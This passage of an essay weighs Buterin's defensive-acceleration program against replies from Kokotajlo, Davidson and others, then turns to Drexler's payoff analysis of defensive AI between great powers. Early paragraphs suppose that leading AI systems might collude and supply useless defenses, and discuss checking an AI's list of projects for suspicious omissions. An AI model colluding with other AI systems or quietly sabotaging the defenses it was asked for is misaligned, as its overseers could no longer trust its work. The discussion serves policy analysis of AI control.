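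Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, replied that nobody in the scenario learns how to make an AI loyal to anyone, and he thought defenders six months behind would probably lose. Tom Davidson answered that installing physical defenses and taking over the world would both take years, so a six-month gap might not matter much. Abram Demski raised the harder problem that the best AI systems might all cooperate with each other and supply defenses that don't work.

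Davidson suggested that a company could ask its AI for the 50 most promising defensive projects, ask human experts for their own 50, and treat a good idea missing from the AI's list as a warning. Kokotajlo doubted that people would agree on what the omission meant. He said the public can't easily tell whether OpenAI avoids stricter governance for bad reasons or merely disagrees about what is needed. Lukas Finnveden thought the check could work if nearly everyone at the company supported it. These replies seem to weaken d/acc more than any doubt about air filters does, because they show that d/acc still depends on making at least one capable AI system loyal to the defenders.

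Eliezer Yudkowsky, another critic, asked why nobody had built an AI that could talk people out of delusions that other AI systems had encouraged. His question is a fair test of whether defenses arrive first. One missing tool doesn't show that the whole program fails, but AI developers had the skill to build it and should have known about the problem.

Kokotajlo also rejected a general preference for what Buterin calls "armor the sheep" over "hunt down all the wolves". Societies prevent murder mostly by catching murderers, since making everyone wear body armor would be impractical. Buterin prefers armor because a powerful AI could take over a central policing system and use it to attack. Both points can be true, and they suggest using armor where it is practical and policing the few dangers that no armor can stop.

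The other main objection is that decentralization spreads danger, which is the core argument for concentrated power. Buterin replies that defense becomes unrealistic when one actor gets far ahead of everyone else. He therefore sees hostility to open AI models as a growing risk, and Kokotajlo agreed. But Buterin doesn't think making the most advanced AI more capable is good just because the result is open. In 2023 he doubted that a balance among many superintelligent systems could last, since the strongest might improve itself and get far ahead of the rest. He now relies on such a balance lasting at least long enough to build defenses.

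Openness probably helps in some domains but not in others. Software fixes can reach everyone quickly, but defenders could not protect people as quickly from a pathogen designed with an open tool, at least until vaccines become much faster to make.

### Security between great powers

Eric Drexler, who co-wrote *Comparative Ecology* with Mark Miller, argues in *Coercive Cooperation* that AI could design and produce defensive weapons on a huge scale, along with ways to verify that these weapons can't be used to attack. That would put rival powers in the safest of Jervis's four worlds, where defense has the advantage and states can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones.

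Drexler gives illustrative values to the outcomes when two great powers each choose between defense and seeking domination. If both choose defense, each gets 95. If only one seeks domination, it gets 100 and the other loses 100. If both seek domination, each could get anything from a gain of 100 to a loss of 100, which averages 0 at even odds.

By these numbers, a state gains slightly by cheating if its rival never notices. But if the rival would respond to detected cheating with an even race, cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of detection passes 5 percent. A state that fears being cheated should prefer cooperation to a race unless it sees about a 49 percent chance that its rival will cheat and win. Drexler admits that his values may understate the pleasure of crushing an enemy. If victory is worth 150 to one state, its rival needs a 44 percent chance of detecting cheating to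 make it not worthwhile.

Drexler thinks the main obstacles are that leaders don't know such security is possible, that their institutions are built for rivalry, and that they don't trust each other. He suggests that a state which understands the opportunity should press its rival to accept a deal that would benefit both. Following Schelling's distinction between threats and warnings, it could warn its rival of dangers that an arms race would bring anyway, rather than threaten a punishment it may not want to carry out.

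The weak point is the technical claim. More capable AI would also help attackers, and more effort by both sides favors defense in some contests but not in others. Drexler answers that advanced AI, "properly positioned, can thwart anything". Even if nobody could stop a pandemic, he says, AI could watch all gene synthesis and prevent anyone from making the pathogen. But getting such systems into position everywhere is most of the problem. A robot that guards a border could also cross it after a change of software, so inspectors would have to keep checking its instructions.

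Drexler acknowledges that monitoring on this scale could become oppressive. He wants to limit it through what he calls structured transparency, in which inspectors learn only agreed facts. For example, they might learn that nobody had ordered a dangerous DNA sequence, without seeing anyone's other orders. Buterin's zero-knowledge proofs could serve the same purpose. But an inspector who sees so little depends on whoever wrote the list of dangerous sequences. The AI systems doing the monitoring would also have to be loyal to more than one government.
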